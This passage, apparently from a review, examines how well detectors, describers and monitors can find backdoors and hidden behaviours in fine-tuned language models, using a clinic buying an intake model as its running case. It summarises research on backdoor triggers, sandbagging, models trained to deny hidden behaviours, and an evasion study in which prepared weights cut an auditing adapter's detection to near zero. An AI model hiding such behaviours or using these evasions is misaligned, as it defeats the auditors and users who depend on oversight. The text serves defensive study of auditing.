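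This test used new adapters, but under conditions similar to those in calibration. Each family had its own detector, and the poisoned adapters used the same two kinds of trigger as in calibration (rare tokens and particular phrases or contexts). In the first version, the clean adapters were trained on standard public datasets of instructions, maths problems, code and reading questions, and the clean test adapters were trained on four of the same datasets. A clean adapter for interviewing patients would resemble neither group closely, so the clinic can't assume the false-alarm rate applies to it.

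The backdoors were also simple. In one Llama matrix, the researchers listed the 20 words that the strongest direction pushed the model toward most, and recorded the rank of a payload word such as "HACKED", or 21 if it was absent. The average rank was 4.75 when 5% of the training examples were poisoned, 9.59 at 3%, and 20.35 at 1%, so at 1% the word was usually absent. A backdoor that left allergies out of a summary would have no fixed word to push toward, and its effect would depend on what each patient had said. Training might need several directions to produce it, and the weight difference would then look less like N.

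Other results suggest that such detectors need recalibrating for each setting. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* tested a different weight statistic, which had an AUC of 1.00 on one Qwen model and 0.65 on a larger one. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful fine-tune scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A threshold set on rank-16 adapters missed every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32.

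Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume an attacker who does not adapt to their detector. They expect that evading it would make a backdoor less effective, but they call robustness against fully adaptive attacks an open problem. *PEFTGuard* (2024) introduced an earlier detector that also needs only the adapter's parameters. It reports that the detector withstood several adaptive attacks and worked on adapter ranks and backdoor types it was not trained on.

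### The TrojAI programme

Research on this problem began before LoRA adapters were common. In 2019, IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, solicited proposals for a programme to detect backdoors, which it calls trojans, in finished AI systems. According to IARPA's *TrojAI* page, the programme held a series of public challenge rounds in fields including images, text, game playing and cybersecurity. Evaluators trained clean and poisoned models, kept some hidden, and ran the competing teams' detectors on the hidden ones. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe the lessons in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*.

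One team used a method much like the LoRA detector, training a classifier on statistics computed from the weights. It reached an AUC of 0.95 on models that answer questions about a text and 0.99 in two rounds on malware detection, but only 0.72 in a third malware round and 0.75 on models that locate objects in images. A weight-based method from another source barely beat chance on the object models. The best competing detector scored 0.93 on them, so those backdoors were detectable by other means.

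Accuracy also tended to fall as models grew. Reese and colleagues suggest that a large model doing a simple task has spare capacity in which a backdoor can be spread thinly. They add that larger models yield more statistics, so a classifier needs more examples to avoid overfitting, and size may therefore not be the whole explanation. The programme did not cover language models with more than 7 billion parameters.

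The programme's comparison groups were better than most because the same evaluators made the clean and the poisoned models. But many detectors were extremely sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data, which a supplier chooses freely and for innocent reasons. Many image detectors that did well on their own round also did poorly when evaluators ran them on models from neighbouring rounds, although some teams' later entries carried over better.

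Some false alarms came from real weaknesses in clean models. These models can learn shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, that work much like backdoors even though nobody planted them. The clinic would want to know about such a weakness, but a flag doesn't prove that the supplier acted in bad faith.

Detectors may also miss backdoors that work only some of the time. For one round, the evaluators admitted only language models whose triggers succeeded more than 95% of the time, and four teams' detectors scored a perfect AUC. When the evaluators then tried these detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, results varied widely, and the worst was close to random guessing. In an earlier round, on question-answering models, less reliable triggers had lowered the typical detector's AUC by less than 0.05. The worse result matters to the clinic because a backdoor that removed an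 allergy from one summary in three could still injure someone.

### Does the detector recognise harm or the training method?

Research that tries to identify what a fine-tune was trained to do provides better evidence on this. In *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, Paul (2026) made 38 adapters for Llama 3.2 3B and computed the size, shape and direction of the weight change in each.

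| Group | Training | Adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Supervised training on preferred answers | 10 |
| Reversed harmlessness | Preference optimisation toward the more harmful answer | 8 |
| Reversed helpfulness | Preference optimisation toward the less helpful answer | 6 |
| Steered | No training; a direction taken from the model's activations and written into the weights | 10 |
| From an earlier pilot | Preference optimisation | 4 |

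A classifier separated the healthy adapters from the others perfectly (AUC 1.00), but every healthy adapter came from supervised training and none of the others did. A classifier that detected only whether an adapter came from supervised training would have achieved the same score. It would also have flagged adapters from any honest supplier who used preference optimisation, a standard method.

The comparison between the two reversed groups is more informative, because Paul trained them with identical settings. The classifier again reached 1.00, though with only five adapters in the test. This is good evidence that the weights carry information about what the training data contained, but weaker evidence that they reveal harm. One group learned from conversations about harmlessness and the other from ones about helpfulness, so the classifier may have recognised the subject of the data rather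 than the reversal. A group trained on the same harmlessness conversations with unreversed preferences would have tested this.

Paul also tested the models on 330 harmful requests. On average, models with healthy adapters complied with 11.2% of them, compared with 26.6% for reversed harmlessness and 15.3% for reversed helpfulness. Across 24 adapters, the rank correlation between the classifier's score and harmful compliance was 0.72. This is weak evidence that the score predicts harm, because nearly all the scores were close to 0 or 1 and the correlation mostly reflects the divide between healthy and other adapters. The reversed-helpfulness group received scores almost as high as the reversed-harmlessness group, although it was only slightly more compliant than the healthy one.

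Within the reversed-harmlessness group, the total size of the weight change had a correlation of about 0.99 with compliance, but both rose with the length of training. If an auditor already knew that a supplier had trained toward harm, the size could indicate how far the training had gone. Without that knowledge, a large change could equally mean that the supplier had trained for a long time on honest patient interviews.

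The classifier failed completely on the steered adapters. Trained on the healthy and preference-optimised groups, it rated every steered adapter as healthier than every preference-optimised one, for an AUC of 0.00. Paul cautions that the steering had broken these models, which produced only incoherent text, so working models made by an unfamiliar method might give a different result. Still, a detector that was perfect on familiar training methods gave its most reassuring scores to models whose fault a clinic could have discovered by asking one question.

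### A better comparison group

In *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026), Africa, Heine and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute took more care to rule out the training method as an explanation. They want to identify, without generating any images, image-generator adapters made to produce child sexual abuse material. They could not train on such material, so they used harmless adapters as a stand-in, each trained on faces of one apparent age group.

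All the faces came from one dataset, and the researchers randomised the rank, learning rate, optimiser and captioning for every adapter. From each changed matrix they took only u₁, the output direction with the largest singular value. A classifier using these directions distinguished adapters trained on children, young people and adults with an AUC of 0.993. Attempts to predict the rank, learning rate and optimiser from the same directions gave results near chance, between 0.43 and 0.55, so the classifier was detecting what the adapters had learned rather than their training settings.

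This doesn't show that the classifier would recognise the harmful adapters themselves, which differ from the stand-ins in more than age. Another limitation is that Africa and colleagues studied image generators, and a subject such as a face may be easier to detect in their weights than a slight bias is in a language model's. But the study's design would suit the clinic's problem. Someone building a detector for slanted intake assistants could train many honest and slanted ones on similar dialogues, vary the settings at random in both groups, and check that the detector's score did not predict the settings.

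### Rank-1 truncation

Singular values can also help an auditor bring out a hidden behaviour. Rank-1 truncation keeps only the largest piece, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ, of the change to each matrix. For M, that piece is [2 2; 2 2]. The auditor adds the truncated changes to the base model and questions the resulting model. The auditor hopes that the largest piece contains the hidden behaviour and the smaller ones contain any later training not to confess it, but no one has confirmed that the pieces divide in this way.

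Researchers tried this on the AuditBench models. They asked each truncated model 15 questions that invite a confession, and an agent then made ten guesses based on the answers. The agent succeeded in 85% to 98% of attempts on models trained on documents, but in only 18% to 38% on models trained on chat transcripts. Both sets of models have the same 14 behaviours, so the behaviours cannot explain the gap.

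One likely reason is that truncation can at best undo the training against confession, and before that training the document-trained models, whose documents describe the behaviour in words, admitted to it 59% of the time, compared with 10.5% for the transcript-trained models. The changes in document-trained models were also more concentrated in their largest piece, which should make truncation cleaner. When the researchers applied the method to the model with 52 habits described earlier, keeping only the largest piece revealed none of the habits, and keeping two or three pieces revealed three.

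Like the other AuditBench results, these success rates don't give a miss rate or a false-alarm rate. It is also unclear how much inspecting the weights contributed, because text completion, which doesn't inspect them, showed a similar gap between the two sets of models, though with a different agent.

### Watching the weights while the model runs

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) uses the top singular vectors of the weight differences to monitor a model while it runs. In each layer, the method takes two matrices that write directly into the information the layers share, and keeps the 20 strongest output directions from each matrix's weight difference. This gives 1,280 directions for a model with 32 layers. The monitor measures how closely the model's activations align with each direction, on a scale from −1 to 1, and records the highest and lowest values so far. It flags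 any conversation that produces a value outside the recorded range, then widens the range to include that value.

False alarms become rarer with use. After n − 1 ordinary conversations, the next one has a 1/n chance of setting a new high along any given direction and the same chance of setting a new low. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n. For 1,280 directions, that is at most about 1% after 256,000 conversations.

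Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on models that comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present.

| Training method | Triggered responses flagged | Ordinary chats flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, five trigger types | 67% to 100% | 0.20% to 0.42% |
| All weights, three trigger types | 56% to 99% | 0.97% to 1.04% |
| Reinforcement learning, one trigger type | 99.8% | 0.70% |

The detection rate was 100% for four of the five LoRA triggers. The fifth used the words "2024" and "OpenAI", and Zhong and Raghunathan believe its rate was lower because both words are common in the ordinary chats used to set the normal range. Detection was much better with other trigger words.

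A false-alarm rate of 1% means that the monitor flags one ordinary chat in a hundred. It doesn't measure how many harmless fine-tunes an auditor would reject, because the test compared conversations, not models. The triggered prompts were also harmful requests, so the monitor might have reacted to the harm instead of the trigger. The researchers checked this for one model and found a direction that separated prompts with the trigger from those without it, among both harmful and harmless prompts.

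The same directions can also reveal what else a model learned. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a large set of ordinary chats through three public chat models and read the ones that scored highest or lowest along each direction. Many were about marketing plans, equations or prompts for an image generator. OLMo's published training data confirmed that its fine-tuning had covered several of these subjects, so harmless fine-tuning evidently produces strong directions too.

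Used this way before deployment, the method cannot reveal a backdoor whose trigger never occurs in the test conversations, as Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge. It could be more useful to the clinic once patients are using the model, because it might catch a trigger the first time one appears. At 200 interviews a day and a false-alarm rate of 1%, staff would have to review about two false alarms a day. Zhong and Raghunathan also state that the method is not adversarially robust, so an absence of alerts would be weaker evidence that the model is safe if the supplier had known the clinic would use this method.

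## How far should a clean verdict lower suspicion?

Before the clinic tests its intake model, it already has some suspicion that the model is harmful, however rough. A clean verdict should lower that suspicion by an amount the clinic can calculate. Write H for a harmful fine-tune, N for a harmless one and C for a clean verdict. P(H | C) is then the probability that a fine-tune is harmful, given that it received a clean verdict. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability after new evidence, gives

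P(H | C) = P(C | H) × P(H) / P(C)

P(N | C) = P(C | N) × P(N) / P(C)

Dividing the upper line by the lower one cancels P(C). What remains is a rule about odds, where the odds of harm are the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm:

odds after the verdict = odds before it × P(C | H) / P(C | N)

The last factor is the likelihood ratio of a clean verdict, m / (1 − f), where m is the miss rate and f is the false-alarm rate.

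Suppose the clinic starts with a 2% suspicion that a fine-tune is harmful, and its tool has a miss rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. The initial odds are 2 to 98, or 0.0204. A clean verdict has a likelihood ratio of 0.10 / 0.90, or 0.11, so it lowers the odds to 0.0023 and the suspicion to about 0.23%. Counting gives the same answer. Of 10,000 such fine-tunes, 200 are harmful and 9,800 are harmless. The tool passes 20 of the harmful ones and 8,820 of the harmless ones, so 20 of the 8,840 that pass, or about 0.23%, are harmful.

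The 2% starting figure is an assumption, and the clinic would have to supply its own. If the clinic started at 20%, perhaps because the supplier had an obvious commercial motive, the same verdict would lower its suspicion to 2.7%.

The result depends even more on whether the miss rate applies to this supplier. In the table below, the tool misses 10% of harmful fine-tunes from suppliers who made no preparations but 90% of those from adaptive suppliers.

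| Harmful suppliers | Harmful fine-tunes that pass, of 200 | Harmless fine-tunes that pass, of 9,800 | Suspicion after a clean verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None adaptive | 20 | 8,820 | 0.23% |
| Half adaptive | 100 | 8,820 | 1.1% |
| All adaptive | 180 | 8,820 | 2.0% |

If all the harmful suppliers are adaptive, harmful and harmless fine-tunes pass equally often, so a clean verdict doesn't lower suspicion. If half are adaptive, a clean verdict still lowers suspicion by almost half, but 90 of the 100 harmful fine-tunes that pass come from adaptive suppliers, because the tool mostly filters out the careless ones.

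### Why false alarms matter to a clean verdict

A clean verdict can be uninformative even when the tool's miss rate is low. A tool that ignored the weights and flagged 90% of fine-tunes at random would miss only 10% of harmful ones. It would also pass only 10% of harmless ones, so its likelihood ratio would be 1.

If the miss rate stays at 10%, the ratio is 0.10 when the false-alarm rate is 1%, 0.11 when it is 10%, and 0.20 when it is 50%. The clinic therefore doesn't need a precise false-alarm rate, as long as it has good evidence that the rate is low. Published studies of describers rarely provide that evidence, because few of them test harmless fine-tunes.

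Every fine-tune in the main tests by Goel and colleagues has a topic or headline to find. Boëlle and colleagues ask each AuditBench model 50 questions and count the answers that identify the planted behaviour. They mark an answer as incorrect whether it invents a serious fault or says something bland, so the score doesn't measure how often the describer would raise a false alarm. Shenoy and colleagues left harmless models out of their sandbagging test because they had none built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

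Shenoy and colleagues tried one format that could supply both error rates. They trained a version of their adapter partly on yes-or-no questions, some of which asked whether the model had a named behaviour. Its accuracy on such questions passed 90%. That figure doesn't separate wrong denials from wrong admissions, but if each error rate were 10%, a "no" would have a ratio of 0.11. It would lower suspicion only about the behaviour in the question. If the clinic asked about loyalty to a drug company and got a "no", it would still know nothing about how the model records pain.

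### What is one silent answer worth?

The sandbagging test provides enough figures to calculate how far suspicion should fall. The adapter claimed sandbagging in 33.0% of its answers about the two sandbagging models and 15.8% of its answers about other misaligned models, so it made no such claim in 67.0% and 84.2%, respectively. The likelihood ratio of one answer without the claim is 0.670 / 0.842, or about 0.80. A clinic that began with a 2% suspicion of sandbagging should lower it to 1.6% after one such answer.

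Even this figure is uncertain, because the comparison models had faults. If harmless fine-tunes drew the claim in only 5% of answers, the ratio would be 0.71, and if they drew it in 33%, the absence of the claim would be no reason to lower suspicion.

It is tempting to ask 20 questions and multiply. Twenty factors of 0.80 come to about 0.01, which would reduce a suspicion of 2% to 0.02%. But multiplying is valid only if the answers are independent once we know whether the model sandbags, and answers from one describer about one set of weights are not. Two extreme cases, both consistent with an average of 33%, show how much this matters:

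- The describer has a one-in-three chance of noticing any sandbagger each time it answers. Twenty silent answers in a row would then occur for about 0.03% of sandbaggers, and they would be strong evidence.
- The describer always notices one sandbagger in three and never notices the others. Twenty silent answers would then occur for 67% of sandbaggers, exactly as often as one silent answer, so the other 19 questions would add nothing.

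Results on AuditBench suggest that real tools are somewhere in between. Using chat alone, Sheshadri and colleagues' investigator agent identified excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but deference to mistaken users in only 17 of 64. On one model with a hidden opposition to AI regulation, it succeeded in 1 of 16 runs. With another tool, it succeeded in 14 of 16, so changing the method helped much more than repeating it had.

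The clinic can avoid the problem by treating the whole session as one test. It would fix the 20 questions and the decision rule, run the session on many models known to be harmful or harmless, and count how many of each pass. Those counts give a miss rate and a false-alarm rate for the whole session, and both rates account for the dependence between answers. A different kind of tool may add more evidence if it doesn't fail on the same models.

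### How much can a small test show?

Error rates come from a limited number of test models, and a perfect score on a small test is weaker evidence than it looks. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of no misses among n independent harmful models is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

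| Test models, no errors | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

The LoRA detector from Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues made no errors on 50 poisoned and 50 clean adapters for each of three model families. Each family had its own detector, so the results can't be pooled into one test of 150. For each family, the bound allows a miss rate of up to 5.8%, and the same for false alarms. At those rates, the likelihood ratio would be 0.06, and a clean verdict would lower a suspicion of 2% to 0.13%, rather than to zero as a miss rate of zero would. A reduction to 0.13% is still a strong result for adapters like those in the test.

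The same arithmetic applies to failures. Goel and colleagues recovered 0 of 100 backdoor triggers on each base model, which puts the upper bound on the success rate at 3%. That is 30 times the rate of random guessing among a thousand codes, so the test can't rule out a slight ability to read triggers, but an ability that weak wouldn't help the clinic.

When a test produces some errors, the auditor needs both a lower and an upper bound on its error rate. Shenoy and colleagues' adapter never gave a correct description for 6 of the 56 AuditBench models, a failure rate of 10.7%. The 95% interval for that rate runs from about 4% to 22%. If the true rate were at the lower end, six or more failures would occur only 2.5% of the time, and if it were at the upper end, six or fewer would. The count is too lenient to be a true miss rate, but if it were one, and the false-alarm rate were 10%, a clean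 verdict would lower a 2% suspicion to between 0.09% and 0.5%.

Even that interval is too narrow, because the 56 models aren't independent trials. They are four versions each of 14 behaviours, and a describer that can't recognise a behaviour in one version is more likely to miss it in the others. In the extreme case, the describer would succeed or fail on all four versions together, leaving only 14 independent trials. One failure in 14 gives an upper limit of 34%, and two give 43%.

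### Which fine-tunes does a miss rate describe?

More test models would narrow these intervals, but only for fine-tunes of the same kind. The clinic's supplier did not pick its fine-tune at random from AuditBench, so a miss rate applies to the supplier only if its choices resemble the researchers'. The clinic has to decide which group of test models its fine-tune belongs with (the reference-class problem).

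How far a clean verdict should lower suspicion can depend considerably on which group of test models is used to estimate the detection rate. The four AuditBench groups differ only in how the models were trained. Averaged over all their tools, Sheshadri and colleagues' agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group and 22.2% on the hardest. If every failed run counted as a clean verdict and the false-alarm rate were 10%, a clean verdict would lower a suspicion of 2% to 1.1% for a fine-tune like those in the easiest group and to 1.7% for one like those in the hardest. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a benchmark built around one kind of training could create false confidence in tools that fail on harder models.

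Different tools do worst on different groups of models, so an auditor can't assume the same hardest group for every tool. Boëlle and colleagues tested a describer on smaller AuditBench models. Their reported gains imply that, before they improved it, about 17% of its answers were right on the kind of demonstration-trained models that were hardest for the agent, but only about 8% were right on document-trained models with the same training against confession.

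The form of the fine-tune matters too. Goel and colleagues trained their topic describer on rank-1 adapters, and it also worked well on adapters of higher rank. On fine-tunes that changed all the weights, it did well with a Gemma base model but noticeably worse with a Qwen model. A clinic that received a complete set of weights should therefore not rely on a miss rate measured on adapters.

High scores may also depend on familiar content. In another experiment, Boëlle and colleagues tested describers on fine-tunes for ordinary language tasks such as translation and classification, and average grades reached 4.84 out of 5. The 90 test models were new, but the describer had trained on another fine-tune for each task. Those grades measure how well it recognises a known task in a new file, but the clinic is worried about a fault absent from the describer's training.

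The clinic could get more relevant error rates by testing the inspection on a separate set of honest and slanted intake assistants, like those proposed earlier for building a detector. Those rates would be a reasonable estimate for a model whose supplier did something harmful through carelessness or never thought about an audit.

Against a supplier who adapts to the inspection, the relevant figure is the highest miss rate the supplier can reach while keeping the harmful behaviour. Suppose a tool misses 5% of harmful fine-tunes made by each of nine methods and 90% of those made by a tenth. Its average miss rate is 13.5%. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, that gives a likelihood ratio of 0.15, so a clean verdict lowers a 2% suspicion to 0.3%. But a supplier who knows about the tenth method will use it, which raises the ratio to 1, and a clean verdict then leaves the suspicion at 2%.

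No benchmark can measure that figure directly. The worst result researchers have found is only a lower bound, since a supplier might find a method they did not try. An average over many kinds of test model doesn't give an upper bound, however large the sample.

### Does silence show absence?

When a describer reports nothing, it may have found nothing, or it may have detected a fault without putting it into words. The calculations so far count both cases as the same outcome. The most detailed evidence on this distinction comes from activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Because they read activations rather than weights, the results below don't measure the miss rate of any weight-reading tool. The results are still relevant because both kinds of tool are language models that have learned to describe another model's internals,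 and both can fail to put what they detect into words.

In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) tested whether an oracle's confidence is calibrated, meaning, for example, that the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. They used models that each give hints about one of 20 secret words but never say it. They asked four oracles to name the word, with 6,000 trials for each oracle and method.

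An oracle's stated confidence was no guide to its accuracy. Asked for a number from 0 to 100, one oracle replied "100" in essentially every trial but named the right word in only 22% of them. Another was, on average, more confident when it was wrong. Agreement between repeated answers was a better measure of confidence. The researchers sampled 20 answers and used the share that gave the most common word. At the standard randomness setting, the average gap between this measure and accuracy was 6 to 18 percentage points, compared with 56 to 78 for the stated numbers. If a describer behaves the same way, the clinic should disregard assurances such as "I am certain that this model has no hidden bias".

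Agreement helps an auditor judge an answer only when the oracle gives a specific one. In most wrong answers, the oracle named none of the 20 candidate words and wrote something generic, such as "secret" or "password", or nothing at all. Torrielli and colleagues then had the oracle score each candidate and took the one with the highest probability. Even when none of the 20 sampled answers had named the secret word, this method found it about one time in four, compared with one in twenty by guessing. In those trials, the oracle had some information about the word that 20 free answers had not revealed.

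The clinic could use this method if it could list its concerns, for example by having a describer score the names of the main drug companies. But one candidate always scores highest, even if the model favours no company, so the clinic would need to know what scores harmless intake models produce before it could interpret the result. The method also can't identify a fault that isn't on the list. Torrielli and colleagues regard having neither a list of candidates nor known examples as the hardest situation for an auditor and also the most important.

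A reader can also fail to report something because of how it was trained. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained oracles on activations from models that were hiding a particular word. The oracles often became worse at reporting that word. When the models had been trained only to give clues without saying the word, an ordinary oracle named it in 94% of cases. Oracles trained on a model with a different secret word did so in 71% of cases, and oracles trained on a model with the same word did so in 35%.

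A simple classifier applied to the oracle's internal states could still identify the word far more often than chance. When Bersia and Gaintseva removed the oracle's training changes from a group of its middle layers, the probability of the right word rose again. They conclude that the oracle had learned not to report the word, though it could still represent it.

They also tested models that hid two words, "leaf" and "moon". An oracle trained on a "leaf" model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and an oracle trained on a "moon" model did the reverse. An auditor who used either oracle might get a correct answer, conclude that the oracle was working, and never learn about the other word. Similarly, a describer that correctly reports one quirk of the intake model could miss another.

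This evidence covers only one base model and five words, and the effect was smaller when the models had learned to refuse questions about their secret, a setting where all the oracles were less accurate. But Shenoy and colleagues' adapter, a tool for auditing weight changes, was also worse at reporting behaviours already in its base model during training, though the cause may be different.

The clinic should therefore be wary of a describer trained only on fine-tunes that share a background, such as intake assistants from one supplier. If they all slightly favoured the same drug company, the describer might learn to treat that as normal. One check is to train the feared fault into an otherwise honest intake model and see whether the describer reports it. If it doesn't, the lack of such a report on the supplier's model is no reason to think the fault is absent.

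## What changes when the supplier knows the test and controls the weights?

Nearly all the error rates reported so far come from fine-tunes whose makers were not trying to get past a weight inspection, but the supplier of the clinic's intake model might be. The supplier's options for getting past it depend on where the trust boundary lies, and therefore on how the fine-tune is delivered.

| Form of delivery | What the supplier controls | Do published error rates apply? | What a clean verdict is worth | Can the supplier run the tool first? |
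|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, sent to a provider that trains and audits the model | The data and a few settings | Roughly, if the fine-tune resembles the test models; nobody has measured them against data designed to fool the tool | Moderate evidence | Only by training a copy, which requires an open base and a public tool |
| Adapter for a base that the auditor holds | The data, the training and every number in the adapter | Only for suppliers who did not prepare | Some evidence against carelessness, little against an adaptive adversary | Yes, if the tool is public |
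| Complete set of weights | Every number in the model | Only for suppliers who did not prepare; one tool has failed almost completely against prepared weights | Some evidence against carelessness, none against a supplier who prepared in that way | Yes, if the tool is public |

A model belongs in the top row only if the provider that trained it also inspected it and still hosts it. If the supplier downloaded the adapter from the provider and then sent it to the clinic, the supplier could have changed the file before sending it, so the model belongs in the middle row.

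Shenoy and colleagues publicly released their adapters, test models, training data and code, and anyone can download *LoRAcle*. Other researchers can therefore check the results, but a supplier can also inspect its own fine-tune before the clinic does.

### The evasion finding and the reply

Merrill and Medley reported in *Symmetry Defeats Auditing* (May 2026) that controlling the released weights let them cut an introspection adapter's detection rate from 100% to 0% on six fine-tunes and to 20% on a seventh, without noticeably changing the models' outputs. The preparation took about five minutes of CPU time, too little to deter a supplier.

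The seven fine-tunes came from Shenoy and colleagues' own collection, and most had harmless quirks, such as answering in the style of a manual page. The adapter had detected all seven perfectly beforehand, so they were much easier cases for it than the AuditBench models. Seven is a small sample, but the result was the same for all of them. If they had been chosen at random, the arithmetic for small tests would put the share of similar fine-tunes that can evade the adapter at 65% or more.

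A clean verdict is useless against a supplier who prepares its weights this way. Suppose the tool misses every prepared fine-tune and has a false-alarm rate of 10%. The likelihood ratio is then 1.00 / 0.90, or 1.11, and a clean verdict raises a 2% suspicion to 2.2%, because harmful fine-tunes pass slightly more often than harmless ones. In at least one case, the auditor would have learned more from plain questions. Without the adapter, the seven models revealed their behaviour at rates between 0% and 60%, and the preparation did not affect those rates.

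Merrill and Medley assumed a buyer like the clinic, which receives finished weights from a stranger. When they showed the result to Keshav Shenoy, the adapter's lead author, they learned that his team had instead assumed that a provider trains the model on a customer's data and then inspects it with the adapter. The customer never has access to the weights, so it cannot prepare them in the way the evasion requires.

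The original paper partly supports this reply. Its cipher experiment imitates an attack on a fine-tuning service, and the adapter did fairly well there. But Shenoy and colleagues also present their method as a general way to audit fine-tuned models, and they do not mention who controls the weights when they list its limitations. A clinic that read the paper would have had no reason to think its case was excluded.

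The reply is also incomplete in its own setting, because the cipher attacks were not designed to fool an introspection adapter. A customer who knew about the adapter could train copies of an open base model on different versions of the data, run the public tool on each copy, and submit the data whose copy passed. No one has measured how often that would work.

### What should an auditing paper state?

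The two teams put the trust boundary in different places, and a detection rate alone does not show where the boundary was. Merrill and Medley therefore want every paper on an auditing tool to describe the adversary the tool is meant to withstand, by stating when the adversary can act, what it can access, and what it knows.

Researchers calibrate a tool on one set of models, and auditors later use it on another. An adversary who can change the weights between calibration and the audit may invalidate the calibration. The adversary can also alter the training data and anything the auditor uses as a trusted reference, such as the copy of the base model. Security researchers usually assume that the adversary knows how the defence works and will adapt to it.

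Some of the detector papers described earlier partly answer this by stating that they do not cover an adaptive adversary. A full answer would be one the clinic could compare with its own situation, such as "This miss rate applies to suppliers who send only training data, do not know which tool we use, and cannot change the weights after training."

### The precedent from image classifiers

Research on image classifiers went through a similar stage. In 2013, researchers showed that a tiny change to a picture, often invisible to a person, could make a classifier mislabel it. Many defences followed, and they worked against the attacks their inventors tried. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine recent defences. Seven of them mainly disrupted the calculation that standard attacks use to find such changes, but the changes still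 existed. Attacks designed for each of these seven defences broke six completely and one partially.

Research on image defences showed that a defence's success against existing attacks is weak evidence that it will stop someone who has studied it. Researchers came to expect a stated limit on what the attacker may change and a test by an attacker who knows the defence. Early papers on image defences did state the limit, usually as a maximum change to each pixel, but papers on weight inspection often include neither the limit nor the test.

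The comparison isn't exact, because an attacker on an image classifier can usually try many pictures, while a supplier may get only one chance to submit a fine-tune. But the inspector loses that advantage if the supplier has its own copy of the tool.

Apart from the *PEFTGuard* detector, few tools that read weights have been tested against a supplier who knows the test and controls the weights. Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) ran a partial test in *Weight Oracles*. They trained a language model to answer questions about the raw weights of tiny networks with about 2,000 parameters each. Its training examples contained harmless defects but no backdoors. They then tested it on four kinds of backdoor, including one trained so that the statistics measured by simpler detectors stayed close to the averages for clean networks.

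On the disguised backdoors, the language model had an AUC of 0.82 and the better of two simple detectors had 0.80, so the disguise did not completely hide them from either. Two other kinds of backdoor reduced the simple detector to 0.52 and 0.45, about chance, while the language model scored 0.74 and 0.77. The language model therefore did better on attacks it had not been prepared for. But the disguised backdoors were designed to evade the simple detectors. Kabra and colleagues built none to evade the language model, so its resistance to an adaptive adversary is unknown.

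### Resistance to confession is not resistance to the tool

AuditBench does not fill this gap. Its "adversarial training" was only the training against confession described earlier, and Sheshadri and colleagues describe no training against tools that read a model's activations or weights.

A tool with a good AuditBench score can therefore find behaviours in models that deny them, but it may still fail on a model prepared to defeat it. In the May experiment, for example, such preparation disabled the tool but left the fine-tunes' answers to plain questions unchanged.

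Training against confession affected some tools that use a model's internals, though it was not aimed at them. Sheshadri and colleagues gave their investigator agent five such tools, one at a time. On document-trained models with the milder training against confession, the tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, the tools lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points compared with chat alone. If training with a different purpose can remove a tool's advantage, training aimed at the tool could plausibly do more damage.

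### Is weight inspection structurally unable to work?

Merrill and Medley also suggest, more broadly, that an auditor may be structurally unable to audit a model if an adversary can access the weights between a tool's calibration and its use. They theorise that evasions of the same class could defeat any tool based on a model's internal states.

The experiment covers one tool and seven fine-tunes. The paper extends the argument to Safe LoRA, a method that tries to make a fine-tune safe by confining its weight changes to a set considered harmless, but does not test that extension. It also leaves to future work whether an introspection adapter could learn to withstand the evasion. One counterexample is enough to show that a published detection rate does not hold against every supplier, but showing that no tool could work would take an argument that covers all tools.

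Different weights can compute exactly the same function, so a tool that inspects weights may respond to what a network does or to how its weights express it. Cha, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Function-Preserving Audits of Visual Weight Readers*, using small networks that each store one picture. They built readers that identify the picture from the network's weights, rewrote the weights without changing the picture, and checked whether the readers still identified it correctly.

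| Reader | Shapes: original weights | Shapes: rewritten | Digits: original weights | Digits: rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics of the weights | 96.7% | 24.2% | 33.0% | 11.5% |
| Same statistics, from normalised weights | 97.5% | 97.5% | 33.5% | 33.5% |
| All weights, in a standard form | 71.7% | 71.7% | 33.5% | 33.5% |
| The network's outputs | 100% | 100% | 74.0% | 74.0% |

With six shapes and ten digits to choose from, the first reader's accuracy fell almost to chance. This supports Merrill and Medley's concern, because a reader can be highly accurate and still depend on details that don't affect what the network does. But the other three readers gave the same answers before and after the rewriting, so the weakness is not inherent in reading weights.

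But stability did not make a reader accurate. The two stable readers that used weights identified only a third of the digits, while the reader that used outputs identified nearly three quarters. In another experiment, Cha and colleagues gave a reader all the information needed to reconstruct a network's outputs, but it identified 38.7% of the digits because it had not learned to use that information. When they did the reconstruction for it, accuracy rose to 81.5%.

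The more worrying result for an auditor came from a test on 10,000 photographs. One kind of rewriting lowered a published reader's accuracy only slightly, from 57.8% to 57.6%, but changed 7.3% of its answers. Some wrong answers became right and some right answers became wrong, so the reader would have seemed stable to someone who compared only overall accuracy. The clinic should therefore compare verdicts one model at a time when it checks a tool.

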